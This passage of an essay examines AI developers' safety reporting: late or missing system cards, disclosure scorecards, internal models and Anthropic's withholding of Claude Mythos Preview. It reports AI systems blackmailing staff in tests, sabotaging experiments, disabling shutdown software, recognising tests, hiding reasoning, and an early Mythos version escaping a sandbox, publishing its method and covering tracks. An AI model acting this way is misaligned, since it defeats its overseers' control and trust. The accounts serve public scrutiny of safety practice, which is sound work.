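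He thought Anthropic had not justified releasing Sonnet 4 without the stricter safeguards. It listed scores and thresholds but mostly did not explain what the thresholds meant or which tests had determined its decision. It repeatedly noted that Sonnet 4 was weaker than Opus 4, which does not show that Sonnet 4 was safe. Another reason for doubt, found in the card, is that participants in the weapons trial had used an earlier and probably less capable version of Sonnet 4.

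He also called the thresholds for the weapons trial and the 33 questions "absurd". In the trial, the control group scored 25%, so even perfect plans would have scored only four times as high, and no model could have reached the fivefold uplift that Anthropic associated with significant additional risk. The questions were meant to test whether a model could turn a novice into a threat, yet a model could outperform specialists with doctorates on half of them and still fall well below the threshold.

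On hacking, Anthropic described three simulated networks as key indicators of catastrophic risk, but reported only that Opus 4 had done "generally" better on them than Sonnet 3.7. Sonnet 3.7 had already passed two of the three, so Stein-Perlman reasoned that Opus 4 must have performed well, and he could not see how the company had ruled out danger. He also found that Anthropic had quietly changed its position on a set of laboratory questions. It had said in the Sonnet 3.7 card that the test could no longer rule out the stricter standard, but in the Opus 4 card it just reported scores below the threshold.

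No comment under the post was identified as coming from a company. One reader defended the high thresholds, arguing that current tests overstate how useful models are because real work requires long memory and continual learning, but could not see why Anthropic would then treat one model as potentially dangerous and not the other. That argument might justify a high threshold, but a developer would still have to explain it. Stein-Perlman mainly asked companies to say what would change their minds, and the reporting standard STREAM later included the same request.

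He doubted that test results had much effect on companies' decisions. Opus 4 is a weak counterexample, because although a worrying result accompanied expensive safeguards, the company had already decided to apply them.

### Does bad news hurt the developer?

The coverage can be read as punishing candour. A company that designs harsher tests will find more bad behaviour, and publishing the results brings headlines that a rival avoids by not running the tests or not releasing what it finds. If customers and officials react to those headlines, every developer has a reason to test and publish less. The June study is good evidence for this view, because Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed as often as Opus 4 but had not received the same publicity in May. Developers continued to disclose very different amounts. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, Zvi Mowshowitz contrasted Anthropic's 150 pages on that model with Google's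 brief overview of tests on Gemini 3 Pro, though he complained that both companies had withheld some results.

The opposite reading is that reports of alarming behaviour advertise a model's capability, because a model that can plot against its owner seems capable enough to be worth buying. Axios wrote that Anthropic considered Opus 4 "so powerful" that it had classified a model at Level 3 for the first time. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* dismissed such eval reports as "virtue signaling" for the public and shareholders.

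The blackmail test makes a poor advertisement. Several rival models behaved the same way, so it demonstrated no special ability, and few businesses want an assistant that threatens their staff. Anthropic described the test in three paragraphs on page 28 of the card, and Stein-Perlman presumed that the company had not expected so much attention. The biological finding can more plausibly be read as publicity, since it concerned ability and a senior executive described it dramatically. But Anthropic also added classifiers that use computing power and sometimes block legitimate questions, which a company seeking only publicity would have avoided.

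The headlines may have hurt Anthropic, but they did not stop it from publishing a longer and more disturbing study within about a month. They may have deterred other developers, but there is rarely evidence of a decision not to publish.

### What later system cards changed

Anthropic kept the biological safeguards in place. In 2026 it reported that it had continued to improve them and that some other companies had introduced similar classifiers. Those companies faced the same risk, so they may not have been following Anthropic's example. In the summary of its September 2026 card, Anthropic replaced its earlier hedged wording with a plain "has". It also extended the stricter treatment to its mid-range models, giving Claude Sonnet 5.5 the same chemical and biological protections as Claude Opus 5.

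Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, published in May 2026, reported that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 had avoided blackmail completely in the original test. The company concluded that its earlier safety training had failed to discourage the behaviour because it consisted mostly of chat, with no practice in using tools. Training on examples that closely matched the test reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When staff rewrote the examples so that the model also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to 3%. Training the model to advise users who faced ethical dilemmas worked equally well and seemed to carry over better to unfamiliar situations. Anthropic said the problems it found in the Claude 4 models had convinced it to improve its training. It knew about those problems before it published them, so the publicity may have added urgency but was not necessary for the improvements.

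The perfect scores, which begin with Haiku 4.5, are weaker evidence than they look. When Anthropic released that model, it declined to report full results from these scenarios because the model often recognised them as tests and might behave differently in a real emergency.

Anthropic's alignment assessment was a pilot in 2025, and its 2026 cards covered this problem more directly. In February, the company's assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 included the model's capacity for sabotage and its ability to recognise a test, known as evaluation awareness. By May, in the card for Claude Opus 4.8, the evaluations under the company's safety framework included high-stakes misalignment alongside chemical and biological weapons.

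Researchers also kept finding new failures. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) tested models from six developers in further invented settings. In 11 of 20 runs, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly undermined an AI experiment that it objected to, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 helped a company founder hide a $35,000 payment from investors. The researchers warned against ranking models by these results, because they had searched for failures and adapted the scenarios to particular models. Without that warning, readers could repeat the mistake of May 2025, this time about Google.

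Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argued in 2026 that alignment assessments remain less reliable than system cards suggest, partly because models can probably recognise the tests and might deliberately underperform. Anthropic has accepted that its own methods cannot yet rule out Claude choosing to take catastrophic action.

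## Late reports, missing reports and unreleased models

Anthropic published the system card for Claude Opus 4 when it released the model, so critics could start looking for faults at once. In the same year, Google and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, each released a top model with no safety report. Both had signed voluntary commitments to be open about risk, and neither faced a penalty for breaking them.

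### Gemini 2.5 Pro: a card three weeks late

On 25 March 2025, Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro free for anyone to use and published nothing about safety tests. On 3 April, Tulsee Doshi, head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that this was an "experimental" release, that the company had already run the tests, and that it would publish a model card at the full launch. TIME pointed out that by then Google had rolled the model out to all its hundreds of millions of free users.

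Google's model card came out on 16 April, 22 days after the model, with only a brief section on safety. On 28 April Google expanded it to 17 pages. In the expanded card, Google reported "significant" improvements in areas including hacking, but judged that the model was not yet dangerous. It also mentioned outside testers without naming them.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google had promised to assess each model's risks before deploying it, and to explain how governments and other outsiders took part. The Seoul commitments set no deadline for publication, so Google could argue that a late card broke no promise. According to Fortune (2025), however, Google did break an earlier pledge, made at the White House in 2023. Google's silence about outside testers was harder to defend. *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, a timeline by the campaign group PauseAI, records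 that in April the company did not answer direct questions about whether the UK's AI Security Institute had been involved.

On 29 August PauseAI published an open letter from 60 British parliamentarians (its page now lists 63). In the *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), the parliamentarians asked Google DeepMind's chief executive to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish a timetable for safety reports, and to name the agencies and outside groups that test each model, with dates. According to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025), Google replied that it was already keeping its commitments. But it also told TIME that it had shared the model with the Institute and three private testing firms, and that the Institute had received it only after the public release. Google had not disclosed this in April.

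That admission is the clearest result of the pressure, and it matters because a government test that starts after release cannot inform the decision to release. The British government did little. In July, when a member of parliament asked about Google's compliance, the minister Feryal Clark replied that the government expected all signatories to stand by their agreements and welcomed Google's latest safety framework. Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025), which reproduces the exchange, contains no judgement on whether Google had broken its agreement.

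If the later card is accurate, a reader who took Google's silence as a sign of danger would have been wrong. Other companies were late too. OpenAI took 22 days to publish a safety report on its Deep Research tool, and it declined to write one for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model". The more common such delays are, the less a reader can infer about a model from any one of them.

Google's practice had improved somewhat by 2026. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a scorecard from a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, noted that Google had extended its safety framework to cover manipulation, misalignment and models used inside the company, though its overall grade stayed at C. The parliamentarians had not asked for any of these additions, so their letter probably did not prompt them.

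### Grok 4: what the missing card would have shown

xAI launched Grok 4 on 9 July 2025. In an hour-long demonstration, Musk described it as "better than Ph.D. level", according to Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025). There was no system card, although xAI had signed the Seoul commitments as well.

Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called xAI's release of Grok 4 without a safety report "reckless". He wondered which tests xAI had run, whether it had run them properly, and whether the results called for extra safeguards. Boaz Barak of OpenAI also complained, and named several companies that did publish cards, including China's DeepSeek, according to Futurism's *Ring The Alarm*. Both men worked for competitors, and OpenAI's own record had flaws, but only xAI could answer the questions. Its safety adviser, Dan Hendrycks, said the company had tested for dangerous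 capabilities but gave no results, according to *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025).

The *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), which xAI eventually published, reported that the web version of Grok 4 outscored human experts on two biology tests. It scored 71% to the experts' 22.1% on troubleshooting virology experiments, and 44% to their 38.4% on finding errors in biological protocols. xAI called biology its area of highest concern. It said that because the model was so capable, it had deployed filters against requests for help with biological and chemical weapons, but it still concluded that the overall risk was low.

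xAI's model card for Grok 4 is dated 20 August, six weeks after launch. On 29 August, TIME still reported that no safety report existed, so either xAI published the card after that date or hardly anyone noticed it. xAI did not say when it switched the filters on, so the public may have used Grok 4 without them for a while.

In the first weeks of the Google and xAI cases, each company had a powerful new model and no published report, though someone had said that the tests were done. One model's results turned out to be fairly mild, while the other's included virology scores higher than those of experts. Nobody outside the companies could have known during those weeks which model had which results.

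xAI became more forthcoming for a time. It dated xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) 19 September and xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) 17 November. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), from April, was fuller, with human scores for comparison and a mention of outside evaluators, again unnamed, though the model was already public when xAI wrote it.

Most tables in the fuller card compare Grok 4.20 with Grok 4, but the table on malicious use does not. It reports that planted instructions hijacked the new model in 33% of trials, and that the model complied with 30% of harmful multi-step tasks. The 2025 card reports 2% and 14% for Grok 4 on tests with the same names. The set-ups may have differed, since xAI tested the older model with safety instructions in its prompt, but someone who read only the new card would not know that the results differed.

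Publishing more also gave critics more to use. In August 2025 xAI adopted a risk policy under which a model should give dishonest answers less than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. About a week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a rate of 71.9%. The LessWrong post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* quotes the company's defence that people would use the model for coding and not as a general assistant. Drew, in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*, credited the watchdog AI Lab Watch with spotting the breach in xAI's own documents. Critics could spot it because xAI had published both the limit and the score.

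The improvement may not have lasted. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, and the renamed SpaceXAI launched Grok 4.5 on 8 July, as CNA's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5 model for coding, agentic tasks* reported. Park's *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6* (2026) reported that the model launched without a model card, and Forkast's *Grok 4.6 Matches GPT-5.6 Sol on Composite Intelligence* (2026) reported the same of its successor in August. Cards may have followed, as one did for Grok 4. Criticism probably helped to produce the 2025 cards, but the company also had legal reasons. In December 2025 it revised its framework and declared that it complied with California's new transparency law (xAI, 2025).

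### Nine Chinese developers

SemiAnalysis, a research firm in California, looked for safety disclosures on 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. For 31 of them, or 3.6%, it found a published safety result that it could match to the particular model. Only nine of those results were available at or before launch, The Indian Express reported. The firm found no safety disclosure of any kind for 813 models.

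The 3.6% probably makes the companies look more secretive about their most important models than they are, because of how SemiAnalysis counted. According to Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026), SemiAnalysis required a figure or a substantive finding on something like harmful output, jailbreaks, privacy or dangerous capabilities, and ignored general claims that a developer had tested a model. It did not extend a result for a main model to that model's other sizes and versions, so a developer that reported a result for its flagship and released it in ten sizes would have one model counted with a disclosure and nine without. The total also includes 116 research models. SemiAnalysis itself warned against using the rates to rank companies on safety.

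It also found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published dangerous-capability tests covering hacking, biology and loss of control, a finding that is harder to attribute to the method.

SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American companies. These companies publish cards for some of their major launches, but counting every size and version would reveal gaps there too, including GPT-4.1. Companies can also test a model without publishing the results. DeepSeek says that it runs safety evaluations and simulated attacks, and CAICT, a state-linked institute, invites companies to submit their models for assessment and issues certificates, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026).

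Chinese developers also have less reason to publish. SemiAnalysis noted that Beijing's binding rules mainly govern applications and their effects on users, and do not require risk assessments based on what a model can do. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) found that Chinese labs generally treat safety as a matter of compliance. The lack of a published test is weak evidence about a model if the rules don't require developers to publish one.

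Outsiders can fill some of the gap by testing released models. In October 2026 Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety group, ran 34 evaluations of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash without money or special access from the company, because the model was on sale and any customer could use the same interface. After a warning of imminent shutdown, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests, and in 2% when told to allow the shutdown, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*. The model often seemed to detect that it was being tested, so the rates in ordinary use may differ.

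### What the scorecards measure

Several groups turn disclosures into scores, which are easier to compare than long reports. The best known is the Future of Life Institute's index. For the Summer 2026 edition, its staff gathered evidence up to 3 June on nine companies, covering 37 indicators in six areas. They also sent the companies a survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts then graded each company in each area, weighting the indicators as they saw fit, and the Institute averaged the grades.

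| Company | Overall | Information sharing | Safety frameworks | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B+ | B- | B- |
| OpenAI | C | B- | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | B- | C | C |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | C- | D- |
| Z.ai | D- | D | D- | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D | D- | C- |
| xAI | F | D | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | D- | F | F |

Only four of the 37 indicators are benchmark scores for how models behave. Most of the rest depend on what a company has published, promised or told the Future of Life Institute. The Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the evidence sheet for dangerous-capability tests, cites the pages of system cards that describe a test's scope and method, so a developer that tests thoroughly in private earns little credit. Two indicators come close to measuring cooperation with the Institute's work: whether a company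 answered the survey, and whether it endorsed a 2025 public statement on superintelligence.

Meta's written framework and governance helped it finish one place above Z.ai, a Chinese developer, although the experts gave Z.ai the better grade for current harms. Someone choosing a model to use could reasonably rank the two differently from someone asking which company is easier to hold to account.

Changes over time are also hard to interpret. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh between the winter edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) and the summer edition. The Institute said xAI's evaluations had "gaping holes", including nothing on AI research ability. But the summer edition also added indicators on major incidents and military use, and the Institute keeps individual experts' grades confidential, so outsiders cannot work out how much of the fall was due to xAI's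 conduct. The index also lags behind events. Evidence collection for the winter edition closed on 8 November, just before several major launches, and collection for the summer edition closed a month before Grok 4.5 appeared.

SaferAI, a French non-profit, assessed only the safety frameworks of 12 companies. It used 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other hazardous industries and gave the frameworks scores from 8% to 35%. The low scores are useful evidence that the policies are vague, but they don't show whether staff follow the policies. xAI's policy contained the sort of numerical threshold that the Future of Life Institute wants from other companies, but xAI exceeded it within about a week.

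The 2025 AI Agent Index covers 30 agents, products that use a model to carry out multi-step tasks. Only four had their own system card. A card for the underlying model is a poor substitute, because it may not cover what the product can do once it has access to a browser or a company's files.

Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index comes closest to measuring candour. Its researchers check 100 items, many of them about training data, computing power and how people use a model, and they look for specifics. In Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, for example, an assessor accepted that DeepSeek had clarified where its V3 model's data came from, but objected that it had not separated pages it collected itself from existing public datasets. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored highest, with 95, but it does not build the most capable models, so it has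 less to lose by being open about its own.

None of these scores measures how dangerous a model is. SaferAI's is designed to assess what companies have written, and the Future of Life Institute's also covers their conduct and some test results. A company could improve either score somewhat by writing more. This would be harder with Stanford's score, which gives no credit for a long answer that misses the question.

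### Models that never launch

Developers usually publish system cards when they release a model, so a model that stays inside the company may never get one. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report mentioned such a system, "Model 2", which staff used heavily for coding and for generating data. The company had no plans to release it. It told Axios that it trains many exploratory versions of this kind (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). Customers cannot test these models as Fangcun tested DeepSeek's, so outsiders depend on what the company reports or what its staff tell journalists.

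On 24 November 2026 Axios published an account based on more than two dozen people familiar with discussions inside Anthropic and OpenAI. Many employees doubted that the companies' strongest unreleased models were safe to release, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*. They worried mainly that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for passing tests, can teach it to cheat, and that models increasingly hide their reasoning or give explanations designed to satisfy the people monitoring them. Sources also described tests in which a system had been difficult and sometimes impossible to control, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*.

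Some staff thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted training to stop. They were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* mentions another option, offering them only through specialised business, scientific and mathematical products.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. In their statements, neither company disputed what the employees had said.

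The news report is good evidence that some staff are seriously concerned, but much weaker evidence of how the models behave. Employees who speak to reporters risk their jobs and have no obvious commercial reason to call their own product uncontrollable, so their warnings are harder to dismiss as marketing than an executive's. However, the sources were anonymous, their accounts came without logs or failure rates, and two dozen people may not be typical of the staff at two large companies. Casar, the congressman who had questioned Anthropic about its July incidents, said the public deserved to hear from the employees directly. Whether they can speak safely depends partly on whistleblower law.

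### What developers could report about internal use

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists questions for developers to answer about any model that does "privileged" work inside the company, such as AI research, producing training data, testing other models or maintaining core systems. The questions apply even if the public can use the model too. Such a model could tamper with safety research, plant weaknesses in code or corrupt the data that trains its successor.

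| What to disclose | What outsiders gain | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| How the model relates to public ones | They can infer what safety training it had | Rivals learn of a new model early |
| Where its abilities differ, with scores on research benchmarks | They see sudden jumps in dangerous areas | Good tests are expensive and hard to run reliably |
| Share of computing power going to internal models | They can judge how fast AI research is being automated | It exposes strategy and may prompt rivals to race |
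| Which tasks it does, and how long it works unsteered | They can estimate how bad an accident might be | It reveals working methods and invites scrutiny |
| Share of changes to the training process that a human expert reviews | They see how much oversight there is | A low figure is embarrassing |
| Safeguards, and the results of attempts to defeat them | Specialists can find weaknesses | Attackers, or the model itself, could exploit the details |
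| Scores on tests for deception and similar faults | They can judge whether the safeguards are adequate | Bad scores damage the company's reputation |
| Forbidden uses, who has access, and plans for bad behaviour | They can assess the danger from insiders and see what the company has overlooked | Companies may avoid looking for faults, or cite a laxer rival as an excuse |

For most of these risks, Charnock and colleagues propose that the developer publish a summary and give the sensitive details to a regulator or a trusted outside group. They accept that this cannot protect a company from a regulator who dislikes what it reads. They also prefer regular reports to an extra chapter in each system card, since a card would miss internal work unconnected with a launch. They suggest a report every 90 days or whenever internal use changes significantly. Such reports would fit with the confidential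 summaries California already requires.

Because the full list is demanding, the paper prioritises four items: which bad behaviours the company watches for and how it would respond, how internal models broadly differ from public ones, what safeguards exist, and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. Charnock and colleagues chose these because they offer a large benefit and place little burden on the company. The light burden is also a weakness, because a developer could describe its monitoring and safeguards in much the same words whether or not they worked. Of the four, only the share of reviewed changes is a number that would look bad if oversight were poor. Outsiders would learn more from the results of attempts to defeat the safeguards, but these are not among the priorities.

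Charnock and colleagues concede that outsiders would struggle to verify such reports, but they think developers have little incentive to mislead because a written record could later be used against them. That deterrent works only if someone eventually finds out the truth, which is less likely for a model that nobody outside the company can use. Charnock and colleagues note a stronger check from 2026, when METR assessed the risks of internal use at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together. All four let METR work with the strongest models they had in-house.

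## Claude Mythos Preview, 2026: a model withheld as too dangerous

Developers usually say little about the models they withhold, but occasionally one announces a model and says it is too dangerous to release. OpenAI did this with GPT-2 in 2019, and Anthropic did it with Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. Both times, critics suspected that the announcement was advertising.

### GPT-2 in 2019

GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and had learned to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. Given an opening line, it could write several coherent paragraphs. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI worried that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others and automate spam. The company withheld the full model, the training code and the data, but published a paper and a version less than a tenth of the size. It called this an experiment, said it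 was not sure the decision was right, and expected that some researchers could reproduce the model anyway. Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, co-wrote the post.

Some researchers thought OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2 was a smart precaution and others called it a publicity stunt, according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019). By August 2019, OpenAI had switched to a staged release, publishing progressively larger versions. In its report on the policy, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI defended the gaps between versions as time to analyse risks and benefits. But outsiders had already copied GPT-2. Vanya Cohen, a recent graduate who had recreated it, argued that withholding the model slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed copying, because GPT-2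 was one of the best tools for detecting its own text.

In November OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model and reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". In a survey by its partners at Cornell University, people rated the credibility of the full model's text 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 for the half-sized version that was already public. Another partner had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, which the company thought too low to rely on alone.

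The lack of known misuse does not show whether OpenAI was right to wait. GPT-2 may never have been very dangerous, the delay may have helped, or people may have misused the model without OpenAI noticing, which the company conceded was possible. The release did settle what GPT-2 could do, because anyone could then run it, a chance outsiders did not get with Mythos Preview.

### The leak and the announcement

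The public first heard of Mythos on 26 March 2026, when Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had left a draft blog post about the model in an unsecured, publicly searchable data store. According to Quartz, a researcher who examined the store for Fortune counted nearly 3,000 unpublished files. Anthropic blamed human error in setting up one of its publishing tools. The company confirmed that early customers were trying the model and called it "a step change". In the draft, quoted in Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, Anthropic warned of coming models that could exploit software flaws faster than defenders could respond.

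Shares in security companies fell on the news, with CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks losing more than 5% and Tenable 8.3%, according to Hargreaves Lansdown. The bank Berenberg, however, advised that the functions under discussion were not new in principle. Investors were reacting to a few paragraphs that contained no test results. Because the leaked text was a draft for Anthropic's blog rather than something the company meant to hide, outsiders learned about the model sooner but learned little about what staff privately believed.

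The official announcement, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), followed on 7 April. Anthropic said Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company did not plan to make the model generally available, but gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the two security companies whose shares had dropped in March. It also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. All of them could use the model only for defensive security work. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in usage credits, gave $4 million to open-source groups, and promised a public report within 90 days.

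Anthropic reasoned that the flaws already existed and that other developers would soon have models able to find them, so defenders should get to look for them first. It hoped eventually to offer similar models widely, once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous output.

Anthropic explained in the system card that its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required it to withhold the model. Outsiders therefore could not have predicted the decision from the policy, or cited the policy against Anthropic if the company had released the model. Withholding the model was also a weaker costly signal than it seemed, because partners would have to pay for the model once their credits ran out.

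In the card, Anthropic also made admissions about its own conduct. Staff had been using an early version since 24 February, after a 24-hour review that was the company's first of its kind. A tester told one early version to try to escape from a sandbox and send the researcher a message. It did both, then, unasked, posted details of its method on obscure but public websites. Other early versions occasionally broke rules and tried to cover their tracks. Anthropic wrote that it had not known how risky these versions were when it began using them, and that its automated tests had not made the problem clear.

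Anthropic judged the finished model to be the best aligned it had built, but also probably the one that posed the greatest alignment risk. It compared the model to an expert mountain guide, who may put clients in more danger than a careless novice by leading harder climbs. The sandbox story might impress a customer, but the failure of Anthropic's own checks would not. A company interested only in publicity could easily have left that failure out.

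### What readers could check in April

Readers could learn the most from the flaws that had been patched. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026), the technical account that accompanied the announcement, described a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. When two computers exchange data, the receiver acknowledges which stretches have arrived. OpenBSD checked that the end of an acknowledged stretch was plausible, but not the start. An attacker could supply a start value so far out of range that the arithmetic overflowed, and the system then treated the number as both too low and too high. It tried to write to a location that did not exist, and crashed.

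Any programmer could compare that explanation with the code and the fix, and confirm that the flaw was real and that human reviewers had missed it since 1998. But they had to take Anthropic's word that the model had found it unaided, and that about a thousand runs had cost under $20,000. The three flaws in the announcement were showpieces, but one of them, a 16-year-old bug in the video software FFmpeg, was less alarming than its age suggested. Carlini and colleagues rated it as less than critical and thought it would be hard to exploit.

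Most of the claims concerned flaws that readers could not see. More than 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched, so Anthropic described some only in outline, including four that the model had chained together to attack a web browser. The estimate of "thousands" was partly an extrapolation. Contractors had reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them, and Carlini and colleagues reasoned that if this held for the rest, there would be over a thousand more critical flaws. Readers also had no way to test their account of engineers with no security training who asked the model for an attack in the evening and had a working one by morning.

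Outsiders could only partly check the benchmark scores, because they knew the tests but could not run the model. Mythos Preview scored 0.83 on CyberGym, a public set of 1,507 tasks about known software flaws, while Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model, scored 0.67. Mythos Preview also solved every challenge it attempted on Cybench, but this mainly showed that the benchmark had become too easy.

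The most dramatic comparison was on Firefox, where Mythos Preview turned known flaws in the browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks 181 times. Opus 4.6 had done so only twice in several hundred attempts. But the test left out the browser's sandbox and other defences, and Anthropic added in the card that almost every success had relied on the same two bugs. When staff removed those bugs, the new model still did better than the old ones. The result is good evidence that Mythos Preview was much more skilled at exploiting flaws, though the 181 successes were not all different ways into Firefox.

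Finally, Anthropic forecast a difficult transition followed by a world in which defenders had the advantage. It based this on the history of fuzzers, tools that feed a program random input until it crashes. People once feared that fuzzers would help attackers, but they are now standard for defence. The analogy is reasonable, but the forecast gave no dates or quantities, so it would be hard to prove wrong. Anthropic also predicted that similar abilities would soon spread to other models, which was easier to test.

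### Proof without publication

The best evidence that a model can break into important software is a list of the vulnerabilities it found, but anyone who reads that list can use it to attack the software. Security researchers therefore tell the software's maintainers first and give them time to write a fix. They usually wait up to 90 days before publishing the details, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets out similar principles. The wait after a patch is necessary because the patch reveals the flaw it fixes. Carlini and colleagues reported that Mythos Preview could build a working attack from little more than a flaw's public identifier and the code change that fixed it, so everyone who had not yet updated was at risk.

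As a partial solution, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash of its report on each of several unpatched flaws. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a document. Nobody can feasibly work backwards from the string to the document, or write a different document that produces the same string. When Anthropic later reveals a report, anyone can calculate its hash and check that it matches the published one. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) gives the steps.

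A match proves that the company had that exact document when it published the hash. Carlini and colleagues admitted that the hash proves nothing about the contents, and that the files could be empty. A hash also doesn't show whether the model found the flaw without help, or how many false alarms staff discarded. The promised deadline for revealing a document starts only when Anthropic reports the flaw to the maintainer, so a flaw waiting in the company's queue has no deadline.

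Anthropic withheld more in April than security required. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objected that the company had given no false-positive rate (the share of reported flaws that turn out not to be real) and no comparison with existing security tools. Neither would help an attacker. Carlini and colleagues partly addressed this in the technical post, reporting that they had seen no false positives among the memory errors in FFmpeg, where a checking tool can confirm each crash. They gave no overall rate for the thousands of flaws in the headline claim.

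### The critics' case

Khlaaf also argued that withholding the model improved Anthropic's reputation for safety and prevented experts from checking its claims. flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos* adds that the cybersecurity section of the 244-page system card contains no count of flaws. The claim of "thousands" of flaws appeared only in the launch posts. Another commentator, interviewed alongside Khlaaf, thought the claims were substantial and rejected the charge of security theatre.

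David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture, which here would mean frightening officials into rules that suit Anthropic and burden its competitors. A company with that aim would benefit from fear of a model that nobody can inspect. In its April announcement, however, Anthropic asked for cooperation with governments and suggested an independent body for large security projects. It proposed no rules for its rivals, and the harshest government measure that followed applied to Anthropic itself.

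Another argument was that the model simply continued a trend. Cal Newport's *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?* suggests, based on some early outside tests, that Mythos might be little more than Opus 4.6 tuned to do better on a handful of benchmarks. By Anthropic's own general measure of progress, however, its models had improved between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast in the recent period as before, depending on where staff divided the timeline. The error bars were large, partly because few tests were hard enough for the new model.

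The two sides were often talking about different skills. The security specialist Bruce Schneier called the project "a fantastic PR move" in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, on Schneier on Security, and denied that Mythos was better than other models at *finding* flaws. Anthropic conceded that public models were extremely good at that. Its strongest evidence of a leap was in turning flaws into working attacks, as in the Firefox test. The trend argument weakens the claim that Mythos was exceptional more than the claim that it was dangerous, because a model that is on trend can still be the first to cross a dangerous line.

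### The AI Security Institute's test

The best independent evidence came from the UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The Institute had been testing AI models' hacking skills since 2023, so it could compare the new model with older ones on the same tasks.

The Institute first tested Mythos Preview on capture-the-flag exercises, in which a player must break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The model succeeded 73% of the time at the expert level, at which no model had completed any task before April 2025. The Institute then used a simulated company network in which an attacker must complete 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control. It estimated that this would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, which it did in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared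 with 16 for Opus 4.6.

Those figures support both readings of the trend. Six extra steps look like steady progress, but they separate a partial break-in from a complete takeover, which is much worse for the company under attack.

The simulated network had no active defenders and few protective tools, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The Institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once given access, but would not say whether it could defeat well-defended ones. The model also failed to finish a simulation of an industrial control system, although it got stuck in the ordinary office part of that network. Its results were still improving when it reached the 100-million-token limit, so an attacker who could afford more tokens might get further.

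The test partly addressed Khlaaf's complaint. The Institute, which had no stake in Anthropic's sales, had used the model and found it stronger than its predecessors. But the exercises were artificial, and the Institute did not check Anthropic's most striking claim, that the model had found thousands of flaws in real software. Outsiders also cannot count on such a check every time, since the Institute had no part in testing the later Mythos 5.1.

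### What the later record showed

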